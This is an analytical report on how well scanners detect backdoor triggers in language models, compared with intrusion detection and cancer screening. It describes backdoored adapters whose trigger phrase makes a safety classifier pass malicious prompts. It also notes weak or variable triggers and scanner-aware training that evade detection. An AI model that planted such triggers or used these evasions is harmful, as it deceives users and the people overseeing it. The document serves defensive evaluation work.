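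That comparison only works if the suspect model has changed about as much as the clean models have. A model trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate moves less from its starting point, so its difference from the reference consists mostly of the reference's own changes. This is probably why both clean models trained at that rate caused the false alarms mentioned earlier. After rescaling, the scanner flagged none of the six clean models and still caught all 50 poisoned ones. The score of a model trained at twice the usual rate fell from 23 to 11 times the threshold.

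The rescaling makes sense, but the result of zero out of six is not an independent check because the six include the two models that prompted the fix. Other differences in training could cause new false alarms. For one of the three base models, the threshold is based on a single clean model.

A small group of unusual clean models can dominate the false-positive rate on a hub. If a share $s$ of clean models comes from an unfamiliar training recipe, the overall rate is

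$$f = (1-s)\,f_1 + s\,f_2$$

where $f_1$ is the rate for familiar recipes and $f_2$ the rate for unfamiliar ones. Suppose that testers have established a rate of 0.1% for familiar recipes, but that 10% of the clean models on the hub have another recipe and the scanner flags all of them (invented figures). The overall rate is then about 10%. If 1 in 1,000 models were poisoned and the scanner caught every one, precision would be 1% instead of the expected 50%. Testing more models with the familiar recipe would not reveal the problem. Medical researchers know a similar effect as spectrum bias.

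### What lowers the detection rate

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, planted triggers by training models on poisoned data at different intensities. They tested scanners that reconstruct triggers and scanners that learn from examples to classify models. Both kinds did well on standard benchmarks, but triggers were significantly harder to detect when the training was more aggressive or more conservative. A detection rate measured at one default training setting is therefore likely to be too optimistic.

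Lelle's second scanner gives an idea of what conservative poisoning can do. The adapters in that study detect malicious instructions in prompts, and the trigger, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", makes them label malicious prompts as harmless. (RFCs are numbered technical documents about the internet.) The scanner puts various phrases in front of malicious prompts and flags an adapter if one phrase is much better than average at getting them labelled harmless.

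The scanner caught all 30 poisoned adapters when the list contained other RFC references, even without the exact trigger. When the list contained none, it caught 25. It caught every adapter trained on 20 or more poisoned examples, and the five it missed had each been trained on 15 to 19. At those counts, the trigger worked 31% to 56% of the time on average. TrojAI's testers also found unreliable triggers harder to detect, but only in one of the two rounds they examined.

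Whether such triggers count as misses depends on which attacks the buyer is worried about. A trigger that works a third of the time is good enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly, but a poor choice for one who needs a particular attempt to succeed.

The result also depends on the wording of the phrases. In strongly poisoned adapters, other RFC references activated the trigger 96% of the time, but references to other technical standards in the same format did so only 17% of the time. A tester who tried a wide range of official-sounding citations but no RFCs could miss the trigger. With a different trigger, about an administrator's override, nothing else on the list activated the behaviour and the scanner's main score failed entirely. Unlike the weight statistic's threshold, this scanner's threshold carried over to the larger Qwen model, where it flagged six poisoned adapters and passed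 a clean one, though one clean adapter is very little evidence about false positives.

Triggers without fixed wording are even harder for the Microsoft scanner to find. In the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned, an average of at least two in five leaked outputs contained the trigger, but only 1 of 512 samples from the model with the Harry Potter trigger was relevant. A single relevant sample cannot form the largest group of recurring strings, so the scanner's second step would almost certainly discard it.

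*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* proposes finding such triggers by training a second model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looking for prompts on which the two models still differ. For the Harry Potter model, a group of ordinary questions about the books scored about six standard deviations above the average, although none of them would activate the trigger. The method also ranked the one relevant sample second among the 512.

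This method ranks prompts for a person to read, so it has no false-positive rate until someone chooses a threshold, which isn't easy. The researchers scored 518 groups of prompts for each model. If a clean model's scores were independent and normally distributed, about half of all clean models would have at least one group more than three standard deviations above the average. A score six standard deviations above the average would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but many real triggers may produce weaker signals.

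Scanner performance also depends on the model's size and type. Reese and colleagues conclude from the TrojAI programme that weight analysis works best on smaller models with a reference set, and performs significantly worse on large, complex ones. Trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, particularly on larger models. Detectors built for one kind of AI, such as image recognition, often failed on another, such as language processing, until the teams reworked them. A strong TrojAI result on image classifiers is therefore little evidence that the same technique would work well on a language model.

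Some limits would also remain even with better testing. Cryptographers have proved that an attacker who directly constructs the weights of certain kinds of network can plant triggers that no efficient examination of those weights will detect. In practice, an attacker who knows how a scanner works can often train a model to pass it while keeping the trigger effective.

A scanner can also detect a trigger that no longer works. In one model from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, further training had destroyed the hidden behaviour, but the paper's method still ranked part of the trigger first in the whole vocabulary. Someone had planted that trigger, so the alarm is false only if a trigger must still work to count. Scanners that test behaviour are less likely to raise such alarms, because they detect triggers by their effects.

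### Results side by side

The upper bounds in this table are one-sided 95% limits. They assume that the clean models are independent and resemble the ones a buyer will scan, so the real uncertainty is larger. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a false-positive rate of about 0.09% would make half of all alarms true. Even the lowest bound, 5.8%, is more than 60 times that rate. The true rates may be much lower than the bounds, but these tests are too small to show it.

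| Scanner and test | Poisoned models flagged | Clean models flagged | Upper bound on false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed reply | 36 of 41 (88%) | 0 of 13 (0%) | 21% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, insecure code | 5 of 6 (83%) | Not reported | None |
| BAIT, tested by Shen and colleagues | 66 of 67 (99%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) | 7.3% |
| BAIT, tested by Bullwinkel and colleagues | 43% to 92%, by base model | Not reported | None |
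| ICLScan, tested by Bullwinkel and colleagues | 13 of 36 (36%) | Not reported | None |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, each of three base models | 50 of 50 (100%) | 0 of 50 (0%) | 5.8% |
| Lelle, weight statistic | 30 of 30 (100%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | 53% |
| Lelle, test phrases without RFC references | 25 of 30 (83%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | 53% |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, before rescaling | 50 of 50 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 73% |
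| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, after rescaling | 50 of 50 (100%) | 0 of 6 (0%) | 39% |

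## Evidence from intrusion detection

Tests of scanners for hidden triggers are small and recent, so they can't show what happens when people have to act on alarms for years. People in network security have that experience with automated intrusion detection, which searches records of computer and network activity for signs of an attacker. Researchers have worked on it since about 1980. Nearly all of the records it searches are harmless, so intrusion detectors have the same base-rate problem as model scanners.

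### Axelsson's argument

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the problem for an imaginary site with a few dozen workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. The argument makes four assumptions:

- The computers produce about a million audit records a day. An audit record is a log entry for something a user or program did.
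- Intruders make one or two attempts a day. The calculation uses two.
- Each attempt affects ten audit records on average, an estimate based on an earlier study of the traces that intrusions leave in system logs.
- A single security officer, who probably has other duties, responds to the alarms.

On these assumptions, 20 of the million records belong to intrusions, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Axelsson treats every ten records as one event, so the detector classifies 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions.

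| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision if the detector catches every intrusion | Precision if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |

Even a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 100 false alarms a day at this site, compared with at most two real ones. Axelsson concluded that designers should compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect to catch, not with the number of harmless events.

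The result depends on what counts as one event. If each intrusion affected a single record and the detector judged every record separately, the base rate would be ten times lower. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, one alarm in six would be real, instead of two in three. In a longer version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson acknowledged that the choice of unit needed more study and that the assumed probabilities were subjective.

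### Do people ignore alarms that are mostly false?

Low precision would matter much less if the officer checked every alarm. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, there would be only about three alarms a day. Axelsson's argument therefore also depends on the premise that people stop responding when most alarms are false, even if they have time to check them all.

Axelsson presented this premise as a personal belief in 1999. The longer version supports it with research on operators of power stations, paper mills, steel mills and large ships. Axelsson took these studies to mean that most operators would have lost faith in an alarm system well before half of its alarms were false. Nobody had tested this in intrusion detection. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which describes a platform for experiments on security analysts, still found few quantitative experiments on analysts' performance, but it cites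 research showing that people perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms are common.

Most of the direct evidence comes from interviews. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems and review alarms, and interviewed 21 people from seven centres. Fourteen survey respondents agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. The paper's title comes from an analyst who put the share of false alarms at 99%, "but we still have to look at them". That figure is one person's estimate, and the researchers recruited participants through their own contacts, so it can't be taken as a typical rate.

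The analyst's remark also suggests that people don't simply ignore alarms. Some interviewees said that analysts who monitor other companies' networks tend to report doubtful alarms to the customer because they are afraid of missing an attack. Others said they had lost trust in tools that don't explain their alarms. If buyers of AI models react the same way, they may take a scanner more seriously when it produces a candidate trigger they can test than when it gives only a score.

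The best-known case of an ignored alarm is the 2013 theft of customers' card data from Target, a US retailer. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a new $1.6 million detection system spotted the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who did nothing. Target's staff had also switched off a function that could have deleted the malware automatically. The researchers suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the alarm, but the case doesn't show that earlier false alarms were the reason.

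Analysts seem to be fairly good at judging the alarms they examine. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 analysts six cases based on real alarms from their own centre. The analysts made the right decision 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the true cause. They were taking part in a study, however, so the result is weak evidence of how carefully they would examine the hundredth alarm of a normal day.

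Teams can also change the detector to raise fewer alarms. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) studied nine years of changes to a large public collection of detection rules. When a rule raised too many false alarms, its maintainers often added an exclusion, which stops the rule from raising an alarm in a particular situation. They added exclusions more than five times as often as they withdrew them, and most were still in force three years later. Each exclusion saves work, but some also give attackers a way to avoid detection. A hub would take the same risk if it stopped its scanner from flagging a family of models that often caused false alarms.

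### False alarms and correct alarms about harmless events

A 2019 interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts did not regard false positives as a major problem. Alahmadi and colleagues explain the apparent contradiction by separating two kinds of unwanted alarm. In a false alarm, the tool is wrong and nothing relevant to security has happened. In what analysts call a "benign trigger" (unrelated to hidden triggers in models), the tool correctly detects what it was designed to detect, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for it. For example, a rule might report an outdated version of Java that a company keeps because an old system needs it. According to the interviews, most alarms that people describe as false positives are benign triggers.

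Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, measured the difference at a US supercomputing centre. They classified 14.4 million network alarms from December 2020 to July 2022:

| What the alarm was about | Alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Harmless events, correctly detected | 7,057,012 | 49% |
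| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

Precision is 0.01% if only successful attacks count as true findings, at least 27% if failed attacks also count, and at least 76% if every correct alarm counts. The last figure includes about 2.6 million notices that a logging system had failed. Precision in screening for hidden triggers also depends on what counts as a true finding. An alarm about a harmless ownership fingerprint in a model is equivalent to the Java alarm.

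*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a figure of about 0.01% as evidence that Axelsson's argument still holds. The comparison isn't exact, because Axelsson's figure of two intrusions a day includes failed attempts. The supercomputing centre recorded about 6,800 alarms a day about failed attempts, and about 97% of these were for network scans, in which software probes many addresses for a way in. Attempts are no longer rare on a network like this one, so Axelsson's argument now applies mainly to successful attacks, which are rare.

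Even the 1,114 alarms about successful attacks are misleading, because they came from only three attacks, one of which produced 1,101 of them. A detector that missed the other two attacks would still have raised 99% of these alarms, despite catching only one attack in three.

Analysts may also ignore alarms because they lack the time to check them, which is a simpler explanation than loss of trust. Automatic blocking dealt with 45% of the alarms, which left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) assumes that one analyst can check 12 alarms an hour. At that pace, checking the remaining alarms individually would take about 1,150 hours of work a day, so the team could not have examined each one even if its members had trusted the system completely. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024)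 cites an estimate that up to 67% of security incidents go unresolved, and lack of time may explain much of that too.

### Why unusual behaviour is weak evidence of an attack

Signature detection compares activity with descriptions of known attacks. Anomaly detection learns what is normal for a user or a network and flags departures from it. It can detect new kinds of attack, but most unusual activity is innocent. At one centre that Alahmadi and colleagues visited, analysts investigated a surge of strange traffic and found that it came from a new security tool nobody had told them about. At another, a quiet Friday misled analysts, who then learned to check customers' working hours.

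Better engineering can't fully solve this problem. Suppose 1 in 1,000 harmless events at Axelsson's site is unusual. A perfect anomaly detector would flag all of them, producing 100 false alarms a day. To do better, it would need information about whether an event is hostile as well as whether it is unusual.

Axelsson compared published test results with the target of 1 false positive in 100,000 events. All the results classed as anomaly detection had false-positive rates at least ten times the target. The best signature detector in a large test for DARPA, the US military's research agency, came close to the target.

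This comparison favours signature detectors, but the evidence is limited. The anomaly results came from two detectors in a single study. Another detector, which had learned normal patterns in programs' requests to the operating system, also came close to the target, although Axelsson did not class it as an anomaly detector. The DARPA test used simulated traffic, and the signature detectors caught far fewer of the attacks that were new to them.

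Signatures that are too broad can also cause false alarms. Alahmadi and colleagues describe a rule that matches the words "drop table", which delete data when an attacker inserts them into a database command. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off the alarm. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) notes that several studies describe overly broad rules as a bigger problem than gaps in coverage.

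Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested several ways of ranking alarms on eight datasets. Ranking rare alarm types highest did no better than chance, with an average AUC between 0.31 and 0.48 depending on the time window. Ranking alarms by how many different rules the machine had set off within an hour worked much better, with an average AUC of 0.87. A weighted combination of methods reached 0.92 on datasets not used to set the weights.

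The poor result for rarity partly reflects the datasets. In one, 98% of the alarms came from the attack, so the rare ones were harmless. But in the dataset with the lowest share of real alarms, 44 of 9,186, rarity over one day had an AUC of 0.99. Uetz and colleagues left out another dataset, in which only 2 of 130,000 network alarms came from the attack, because so few real alarms would have made the results unstable. That dataset was probably closer to everyday conditions than the ones they kept. At the supercomputing centre, the three successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could compare with other activity all produced unusually rare combinations of alarms, but three attacks are too few to settle the question.

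Some scanners for hidden triggers, like anomaly detectors, flag models that are merely unfamiliar. Lelle's weight statistic, for example, flagged clean adapters because their rank was unfamiliar. Developers can't avoid this problem by writing signatures of real attacks, because none have been publicly confirmed. Developers of tools that detect malicious model files have real attacks to work from, but those tools still raise many false alarms.

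### What later research achieved

Erbacher reviewed Axelsson's argument about two decades later, with a focus on detectors that don't use signatures. The best false-positive rates had improved by a factor of about ten, but the amount of network data had grown by much more. Erbacher then estimated how many people it would take to check the false alarms of a typical research detector:

1. A large network received 2.5 terabytes of data a day in 2011, or about 104 gigabytes an hour.
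2. At roughly 871 bytes per packet (the small units in which networks carry data), that is 120 million packets an hour.
3. If the detector wrongly flags 0.37% of them, it raises about 443,000 false alarms an hour.
4. At 12 alarms per analyst per hour, checking them all takes about 37,000 analysts on every shift.

The estimate shows that such a detector would be unusable on that network, but it doesn't describe how many alarms security teams face. In an industry survey that Erbacher cites, 37% of large companies reported more than 10,000 alarms a month, or about 14 an hour. The estimate also assumes that an analyst checks each packet separately. If the detector judged whole connections of 100 packets each and had the same error rate, 369 analysts would be enough. That is still far too many, but it shows again how much the workload depends on the unit the detector judges.

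Erbacher's other criticisms apply directly to tests of model scanners. Researchers often report the number of false positives without studying what caused them. They argue that analysts can dismiss most false alarms at a glance, but nobody has checked this. They use the term "false alarm rate" for different quantities. Some calculate it as the share of harmless events that the detector flags, some as the share of alarms that are false, and some as the share of attacks that the detector misses.

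*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (Stamp, 2022) shows how a detector can do well in tests and still overwhelm its users. The detector looks for attackers who misuse legitimate Windows programs, for example by downloading malware with a tool meant for managing certificates. It uses a separate classifier for each program. The 13 classifiers with test results had an average accuracy of 99.4%, and ten of them raised no false alarms. In a further test, the detector caught all 83 malicious commands, some of which it had seen in training, while Windows Defender caught eight.

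When Stamp ran the detector on live commands from many customers' machines, it raised far more false alarms than expected, largely because the live stream was so big. The low base rate, which Stamp blames, explains why most of the alarms were false, but not why there were so many. The live commands may also have been more varied than the harmless ones in the test, as can happen when a model scanner is run on adapters from an unfamiliar training recipe.

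### Where the comparison with networks fails

The clearest difference is volume. A company that acquires 50 models a year would need 2,000 years to examine as many models as Axelsson's site has events in one day. With a false-positive rate of 2%, it would get about one false alarm a year and could investigate every alarm. Alarm fatigue is therefore probably a minor concern for a single buyer, though it is a serious one for a public hub. The buyer's staff may instead see too few alarms to become good at judging them.

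Axelsson's target of 1 false positive in 100,000 doesn't carry over to models, because it follows from a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If 1 in 1,000 models were poisoned, a false-positive rate of 1 in 2,000 would give the same precision.

Other differences make poisoned models harder to catch than intruders. An intruder usually has to do several things after breaking in, and each step is another chance to notice the attack. If a detector has probability $d$ of noticing each of $k$ steps, and the steps are independent, it notices at least one of them with probability

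$$1-(1-d)^k$$

If a detector has a 20% chance of catching an intruder at each of eight independent steps, it has an 83% chance of catching the intruder at least once. Real steps are not fully independent, but repeated chances help even a weak detector. This is probably why counting different rules worked well for Uetz and colleagues. A poisoned model takes no such steps before its trigger appears, and running the same scanner on it eight times would mostly repeat the same result.

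A break-in at the supercomputing centre in November 2021 shows how much detection can depend on what the attacker does after getting in. According to Yang and colleagues, the attacker entered a server through a badly configured database at 03:42, but the network monitor raised no alarm until 03:44, when the attacker used the server to scan 250 outside machines within five seconds. They note that the attack could have been hard to detect if the attacker had stayed dormant. A poisoned model is designed to stay dormant until its trigger appears, and its output may then look like an ordinary mistake.

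Security teams can also learn about attacks that their detectors missed. The centre investigated 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. Network alarms missed four of them, of which account owners noticed two and other people or tools found two. That is a miss rate of 36%, not counting any attacks that nobody discovered. There is no similar list of poisoned models in circulation to compare with a scanner's results.

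Network analysts also get far more feedback about which alarms were real than people who screen models do. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024) describes a public dataset of one million security incidents labelled by customers' own analysts. Those analysts can often ask someone what happened, while a person who downloads a model from an anonymous account may have nobody to ask. One team interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues spent time on a customer's heavy traffic to another company until it learned that the customer had just bought that company.

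A model is easier to investigate than a network in one respect, because it stays the same while people examine it. In the November 2021 attack, the attacker was active for the whole period of about three and a half hours between the first alarm and an analyst blocking the server. A buyer can leave a suspicious model unused for a week, try any input on it and compare its weights with those of the base model.

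## Evidence from medical screening

Security teams can rarely show that acting on an alarm prevented harm, but medical researchers can test this directly by randomly assigning people to a screening test or a comparison group and following both groups for years. Base rates are also low in cancer screening. In NHS-Galleri, a large English trial of a cancer blood test, about 1 in 65 tests came from someone diagnosed with a new cancer within a year.

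### How false alarms accumulate in mammography

US radiologists who screen for breast cancer with digital mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) call back about 12% of patients for more tests, according to *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*. Only 4.4% of the recalls lead to a cancer diagnosis. That percentage is the precision, and the false-positive rate is about 11.5%.

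Patients return every year or two, and each visit brings another chance of a false alarm. *Risk of breast cancer after false‐positive results in mammographic screening* cites US estimates that, over ten years of screening from age 50, about 42% of women screened every two years and about 61% of those screened every year have at least one false alarm. If every annual visit carried an independent 11.5% chance of a false alarm, the figure after ten visits would be about 70%. The 61% estimate is lower, perhaps partly because radiologists tend to call back the same women repeatedly.

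In Europe, the estimate is only 20% after ten visits, which a false-positive rate of about 2% per visit would produce. A test's false-positive rate therefore depends on both the technology and how a programme uses it, such as whether one or two radiologists read each image.

*Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* compares digital mammography with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image, in 903,495 people. Tomosynthesis lowered the ten-year probability of a false alarm by 6.7% with annual screening and by 2.4% with screening every two years. Screening every two years instead of annually lowered it more than tomosynthesis did, with either imaging method.

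An organisation that rescans its models with each new version of a scanner could see a similar build-up of false alarms. If each version wrongly flagged 2% of clean models, independently of the other versions, about 18% of clean models would have been flagged at least once after ten scans.

### A useful programme with mostly false alarms

The US National Lung Screening Trial (NLST) shows that screening can save lives even when almost every alarm is false. It randomly assigned 53,454 current and former heavy smokers to three annual screenings with either low-dose CT, which produces detailed cross-sections of the lungs, or ordinary chest X-rays. *Why and how would we implement a lung cancer screening program?* reports that 356 people in the CT group and 443 in the X-ray group died of lung cancer over a median of 6.5 years, or 20% fewer deaths with CT. The trial prevented one lung cancer death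 for every 320 people screened.

*Circulating Biomarkers for Early Stage Non-Small Cell Lung Carcinoma Detection* reports a "96% false-positive rate" for CT in this trial. That figure is the share of positive scans that were false, so precision was about 4%. CT flagged a much smaller share of healthy people. A review for the US Preventive Services Task Force, cited in *The pros and cons of lung cancer screening*, found false-positive rates between 8% and 49% in the first rounds of lung screening studies.

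When 1 in 1,000 models is poisoned, the example scanner's precision is 4.2%, about the same as that of CT screening. CT screening was worthwhile at that level because a true alarm could save a life and most false alarms did little physical harm. In the NLST, false positives led to an invasive procedure, such as a needle biopsy, for 17 in 1,000 people and to significant complications for 0.4 in 1,000. Screening prevented three or four lung cancer deaths per 1,000 people. So low precision alone is not a good reason to reject a scanner.

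The trial also kept the base rate high by enrolling only people who had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 30 years. The same scans would have produced far fewer true alarms among people who had never smoked.

### What a higher threshold costs

The NLST counted a nodule, a small spot on the lung, as a positive result if it was at least 4 mm across. In 2014, the American College of Radiology published reporting rules called Lung-RADS, which raised the threshold to an average diameter of 6 mm. *Lung cancer in the emergency department* estimates that applying these rules to the NLST scans would have removed 50% to 75% of the false positives. They would have prevented only about a quarter of the invasive procedures that false positives caused, presumably because doctors seldom operated on the smallest nodules.

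However, some nodules below the new threshold are cancers. *Incidence Lung Cancer after a Negative CT Screening* gives some idea of how many, based on a re-reading of 113 NLST scans from people who had passed screening but were later found to have lung cancer. On re-reading, 74 of the scans met the trial's criteria for a positive result and showed a nodule where the cancer later appeared. Under Lung-RADS, the number was 60. The higher threshold would therefore have missed 14 of the 74 cancers, or 19%.

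That probably overstates the loss among all cancers, because the original readers had already missed these 74, which may have been unusually hard to see. *Performance of Lung-RADS in different target populations* describes the loss as slight and the drop in false positives as considerable.

Annual screening also gives patients another chance at detection, because a cancer that is too small to flag this year will often be larger next year. Poisoned models do not become easier to detect over time. If a buyer raises a scanner's threshold and a poisoned model passes, the same scanner will pass it again next year.

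### Blood tests with very few false alarms

Multi-cancer blood tests have far lower false-positive rates than mammography or CT. The best-studied is Galleri, made by the US company GRAIL. The test looks for chemical patterns on fragments of DNA that tumours shed into the blood, and predicts which organ the cancer is in.

Two large studies have measured the accuracy of a multi-cancer early detection blood test in people aged 50 or over with no suspected cancer. PATHFINDER 2, in North America, had no comparison group. *Safety and Performance Results from Pathfinder 2* (Giridhar, McDonnell and colleagues, 2026) reports its results, and *Performance and safety of a multi-cancer early detection test* reports them more fully. NHS-Galleri randomly assigned 142,250 people in England to have their blood either tested or only stored, at up to three annual visits. *Performance of a multi-cancer early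 detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) reports the test's accuracy in that trial.

| | PATHFINDER 2 | NHS-Galleri, all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Tests analysed | 32,007 | 197,146 |
| Positive results | 287 | 1,801 |
| Positive results followed by a cancer diagnosis | 173 | 937 |
| Precision | 60.3% | 52.0% |
| False-positive rate | 0.36% | 0.45% |
| Detection rate | 39.3% | 30.7% |

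The two precision figures differ partly because the studies define a true finding differently. PATHFINDER 2 counts cancers that came back after treatment. The English cancer registry records only new cancers, so NHS-Galleri's main analysis treats an alarm about a returning cancer as false. When Neal and colleagues counted returning cancers too, precision in the first round rose from 58.0% to 60.4%, almost the same as in PATHFINDER 2.

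The precision of 52% depends heavily on the base rate. A positive result in NHS-Galleri had a likelihood ratio of 69, only about one and a half times the 44 assumed for the example scanner. If 1 in 1,000 people tested had cancer, instead of about 1 in 65, the same test would have a precision of about 6.5%. A scanner for hidden triggers with a false-positive rate near 0.5% would therefore raise mostly false alarms on a hub where poisoned models are equally rare.

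The trial measured the false-positive rate on 194,095 tests of people with no cancer diagnosis, so the 95% confidence interval is narrow, from 0.42% to 0.48%. Bullwinkel and colleagues had only 13 clean models on which to measure false positives, which gives a much less precise estimate.

A negative result from Galleri lowers the chance of a cancer diagnosis within a year only slightly, from about 1.5% to 1.1%, because 2,114 of the 3,051 cancers followed a negative result. NHS-Galleri's *How accurate was the test?*, a web page for the public, presents the main figures together clearly: of 200 people tested, two would get a positive result and one of those two would have cancer, and the test detects about a third of cancers. Vendors of AI model scanners could usefully describe their results in the same way.

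Precision fell from 58.0% in the first round to 50.4% in the second and 45.8% in the third. The base rate stayed between 1.5% and 1.6%, but the detection rate fell from 37.2% to about 27%. Many of the easily detected cancers had been found in the first round, and those remaining were harder to find. Similarly, if a hub scanned its whole collection and removed the poisoned models it found, the remaining poisoned models would be mostly of kinds the scanner misses, so a second scan would be less effective than the first.

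### Whether finding more cancers helped

Unlike PATHFINDER 2, NHS-Galleri has an untested group, so it can show whether anyone benefited from testing. *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compares how many people in each group developed stage III or IV cancer, the two most advanced stages, across 12 types of cancer. If testing finds cancers early enough, the tested group should have fewer late-stage cases.

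The tested group had no fewer late-stage cancer diagnoses than the comparison group, with 706 people diagnosed against 688. The rate ratio was 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.14). The planners had projected a reduction of about 20%, well outside that interval.

The result for stage IV alone was more hopeful, with 342 cases in the tested group and 397 in the comparison group, a ratio of 0.86 (0.74 to 1.00). An increase in stage III cancers offset this decrease. The test may have caught some cancers at stage III that would otherwise have reached stage IV, which could help those patients. However, this secondary result is only suggestive, because under the trial's rules it could not be formally tested after the main result had failed.

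Longer follow-up may change the results. NELSON, a Dutch-Belgian trial of CT screening for lung cancer, found no reduction in deaths within five years but a 26% reduction after ten. NHS-Galleri will also compare cancer deaths later, although it was not large enough to be sure of detecting a difference.

Even rare alarms can take up resources that other patients need. Mann and colleagues studied waiting times in the English regions that took part in the trial. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, they found modest delays in the diagnosis of suspected cancer, which may have come from the extra tests that screening generated.

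Experts disagree about the test. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III*, quotes a *New England Journal of Medicine* editorial that gives an unambiguous "no" to screening the whole population with it. In September 2026, an advisory panel to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted that the benefits outweigh the risks for people aged 50 or over. According to Kandel (2026), in *FDA MCGP Panel Vote Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test*, the panel was unanimous on safety but more divided on effectiveness. The Cancer Letter's *FDA advisory committee votes in favor of Galleri approval* (2026) reports that the panel wanted GRAIL to drop its claims about "early" detection, and that the FDA will not consider clinical benefit when deciding on approval. Approval would therefore not show that using the test helps people.

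Nobody appears to have run a comparable trial of model scanners. Such a trial would have to compare rates of break-ins or sabotaged code at organisations that scan their models and at similar ones that don't. Counting the poisoned models found would not be enough, because an organisation's other defences might have prevented harm from those models anyway.

### Spectrum bias

Spectrum bias arises when researchers evaluate a scanner or a medical test on cases that differ from those it will be used on. Typically the diseased cases are too obvious, which makes the detection rate look too high.

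Galleri detected 51.5% of cancers in an earlier validation study, which compared people already known to have cancer with people who did not have it. *Circulating Tumor DNA in Ovarian Cancer* gives the detection rate by stage as 16.8% for stage I, 40.4% for stage II, 77.0% for stage III and 90.1% for stage IV. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of stages in the sample. The same test would detect 53% of cancers in a sample split evenly between stage I and stage IV, but only 31% if 80% were stage I and 20% were stage IV.

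*Early detection of multiple cancers* reports a still higher detection rate, 66.3%, in a study of patients whose doctors had referred them for a cancer investigation. In NHS-Galleri, which tested people with no suspected cancer, the rate was 30.7%. Spectrum bias explains only part of the drop, because the trial counted every cancer diagnosed within a year of the blood sample, including some that may not have existed at the time of the sample. The false-positive rate was close to 0.5% in both the validation study and the trial.

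The closest parallel among model scanners is PickleScan, whose detection rate was much lower on Hugging Face than on a test set. Tests for hidden triggers can overstate detection rates in the same way when researchers plant strong triggers with fixed wording. One TrojAI round included only triggers that worked more than 95% of the time, which is like a cancer study without any stage I patients. To estimate a detection rate for real use, testers would need to know what mix of triggers attackers plant. Until someone finds triggers planted by attackers, the best testers can do is publish separate detection rates for strong and weak triggers, and for fixed and variable ones, as cancer researchers do for stages.

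### Overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis is the discovery of a real but harmless cancer. The biopsy shows cancer, so the case is not a false alarm. Researchers count it as a success when they calculate precision and the detection rate, so a test can look more accurate by finding more harmless disease.

Doctors can rarely tell which patients they have overdiagnosed, because they treat the cancer and never see how it would have progressed untreated. Researchers therefore compare the number of diagnoses between groups. In NHS-Galleri, 3,637 people in the tested group had a cancer diagnosis, compared with 3,400 in the comparison group. If the 237 extra cases are cancers the test found early, similar cancers should appear in the comparison group over the following years and the gap should close. Any gap that remained would suggest overdiagnosis.

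Sasieni and colleagues can't yet distinguish the two explanations. They think early detection is more likely, because patients whose cancers such tests detected have had about average survival for their disease. This evidence is indirect, and The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* treats as an open question whether all the detected cancers would have mattered.

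The counterparts in AI models are harmless ownership fingerprints and triggers that no longer work. If more developers began fingerprinting their models, a hub that counted every planted trigger could report more finds and higher precision each year without making its users safer.

### Why people miss rare targets

Human readers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this at a hospital's breast screening service. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Later, six radiologists read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer, and missed only 12%.

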